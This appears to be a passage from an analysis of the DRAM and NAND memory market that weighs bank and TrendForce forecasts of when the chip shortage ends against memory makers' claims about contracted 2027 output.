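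In October, the Bank of Korea said South Korea's exports could fall as much as $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies curbed their spending on infrastructure, Ganglani reports. That would be up to about a tenth of the country's 2026 exports, which were on track to exceed $1 trillion. The bank's figure estimates the effect of a cut in spending, not how likely one is.

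Investors have been acting as if a cut were quite likely. SK Hynix's shares lost half their value between the middle of the year and late October, and they kept falling. On 23 November they closed at 1,085,000 won, their lowest since April, while Samsung's reached their lowest since March. SK Hynix also postponed a share sale in Solidigm, its American unit, and blamed market volatility and the slide in chip shares.

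Goldman estimated that these share prices already allowed for no growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2028 and for memory prices 40% below its base case. Prices that low would put conventional DRAM at about 205 on the index used above, half its level at the end of 2026 and close to GF's base case. Goldman was recommending both shares, so it had a reason to present the market as too gloomy. Its other stress test is more useful for judging how the makers would behave. In a downturn as severe as recent ones, Samsung's operating profit in 2028 would be 54% below the base case, but its operating margin would still be 35%. A company that profitable would have little need to cut production, so a glut could last longer than in 2023, when losses forced the makers to cut.

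### The memory makers' reply

Memory makers answer that customers have already committed to buy. In November, Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra repeated that about 75% of the company's 2027 output was sold, 张 reports. Micron had 26 long-term agreements by then, up from 16 in June, and the advance payments and financial commitments under them had grown from about $22 billion to $32 billion. Mehrotra added that customers wanted more memory over the next five years than Micron could promise. Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027.

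This is a strong reply about 2027, but TrendForce and Goldman also expect DRAM to be scarce that year. The makers have sold much less for 2028. Some of Micron's agreements also have no price terms, so prices could fall even if customers bought every chip they promised to buy.

Mehrotra also said that customers would not break their contracts lightly, and Goldman's figures support him. Goldman estimates that conventional DRAM prices would have to fall 32–54% below its base case before customers had a real financial reason to default. Applied to its 2028 average, that drop would leave prices at 2.3 to 3.4 times their summer 2025 level. The contracts look safe in Goldman's base case, but some could be at risk in GF's.

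Forecasters who expect memory prices to fall have less reason to mislead than memory makers do. TrendForce sells research to both buyers and sellers of memory, and the banks still recommend the makers' shares. But predicting lower prices can help cause them, because buyers who expect cheaper memory next quarter delay orders and use up their inventory.

### Which forecasts contradict Tan?

Morales (2026), in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, compares TrendForce's timetable with the makers'. Of the makers' dates, only SK Hynix's, 2030, is years later than TrendForce's, and Tan's date may be the same as TrendForce's. The table compares each forecast with early 2028, the earliest date Tan could have meant.

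| Forecast | What happens to prices | Does it contradict Tan? |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's base case for DRAM, in GeekRadar | First fall in the first quarter of 2028 | No |
| TrendForce's pessimistic case for DRAM, in GeekRadar | First fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Yes, by about one quarter |
| TrendForce on NAND flash, in 金融界 | Flat or falling in the first quarter of 2027, then falling | Yes, for NAND flash |
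| Counterpoint, in EconoTimes | Stable from around mid-2027 | No, since a plateau is not a fall |
| Goldman Sachs on DRAM, in 张 | Lower on average in 2028 | No |
| GF Securities on DRAM, in TechRadar | Halved in 2028 | No |

If Tan meant that the shortage would last until the end of 2028, TrendForce's base case contradicts him too, and Goldman's and GF's forecasts probably do. The July warnings of a glut "by 2028" are ambiguous, because a surplus at the start of that year would mean the shortage had ended in 2027, while one that built up during the year would fit his date.

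Prices could also fall before buyers can get all the memory they need. Goldman expects conventional DRAM to get cheaper in 2028 while supply is still 1.2% short. Samsung has said only that some shortage will remain in 2028, which is consistent with Goldman's forecast. Micron expects a much tighter 2028, and its forecast conflicts most directly with those of TrendForce and Goldman.
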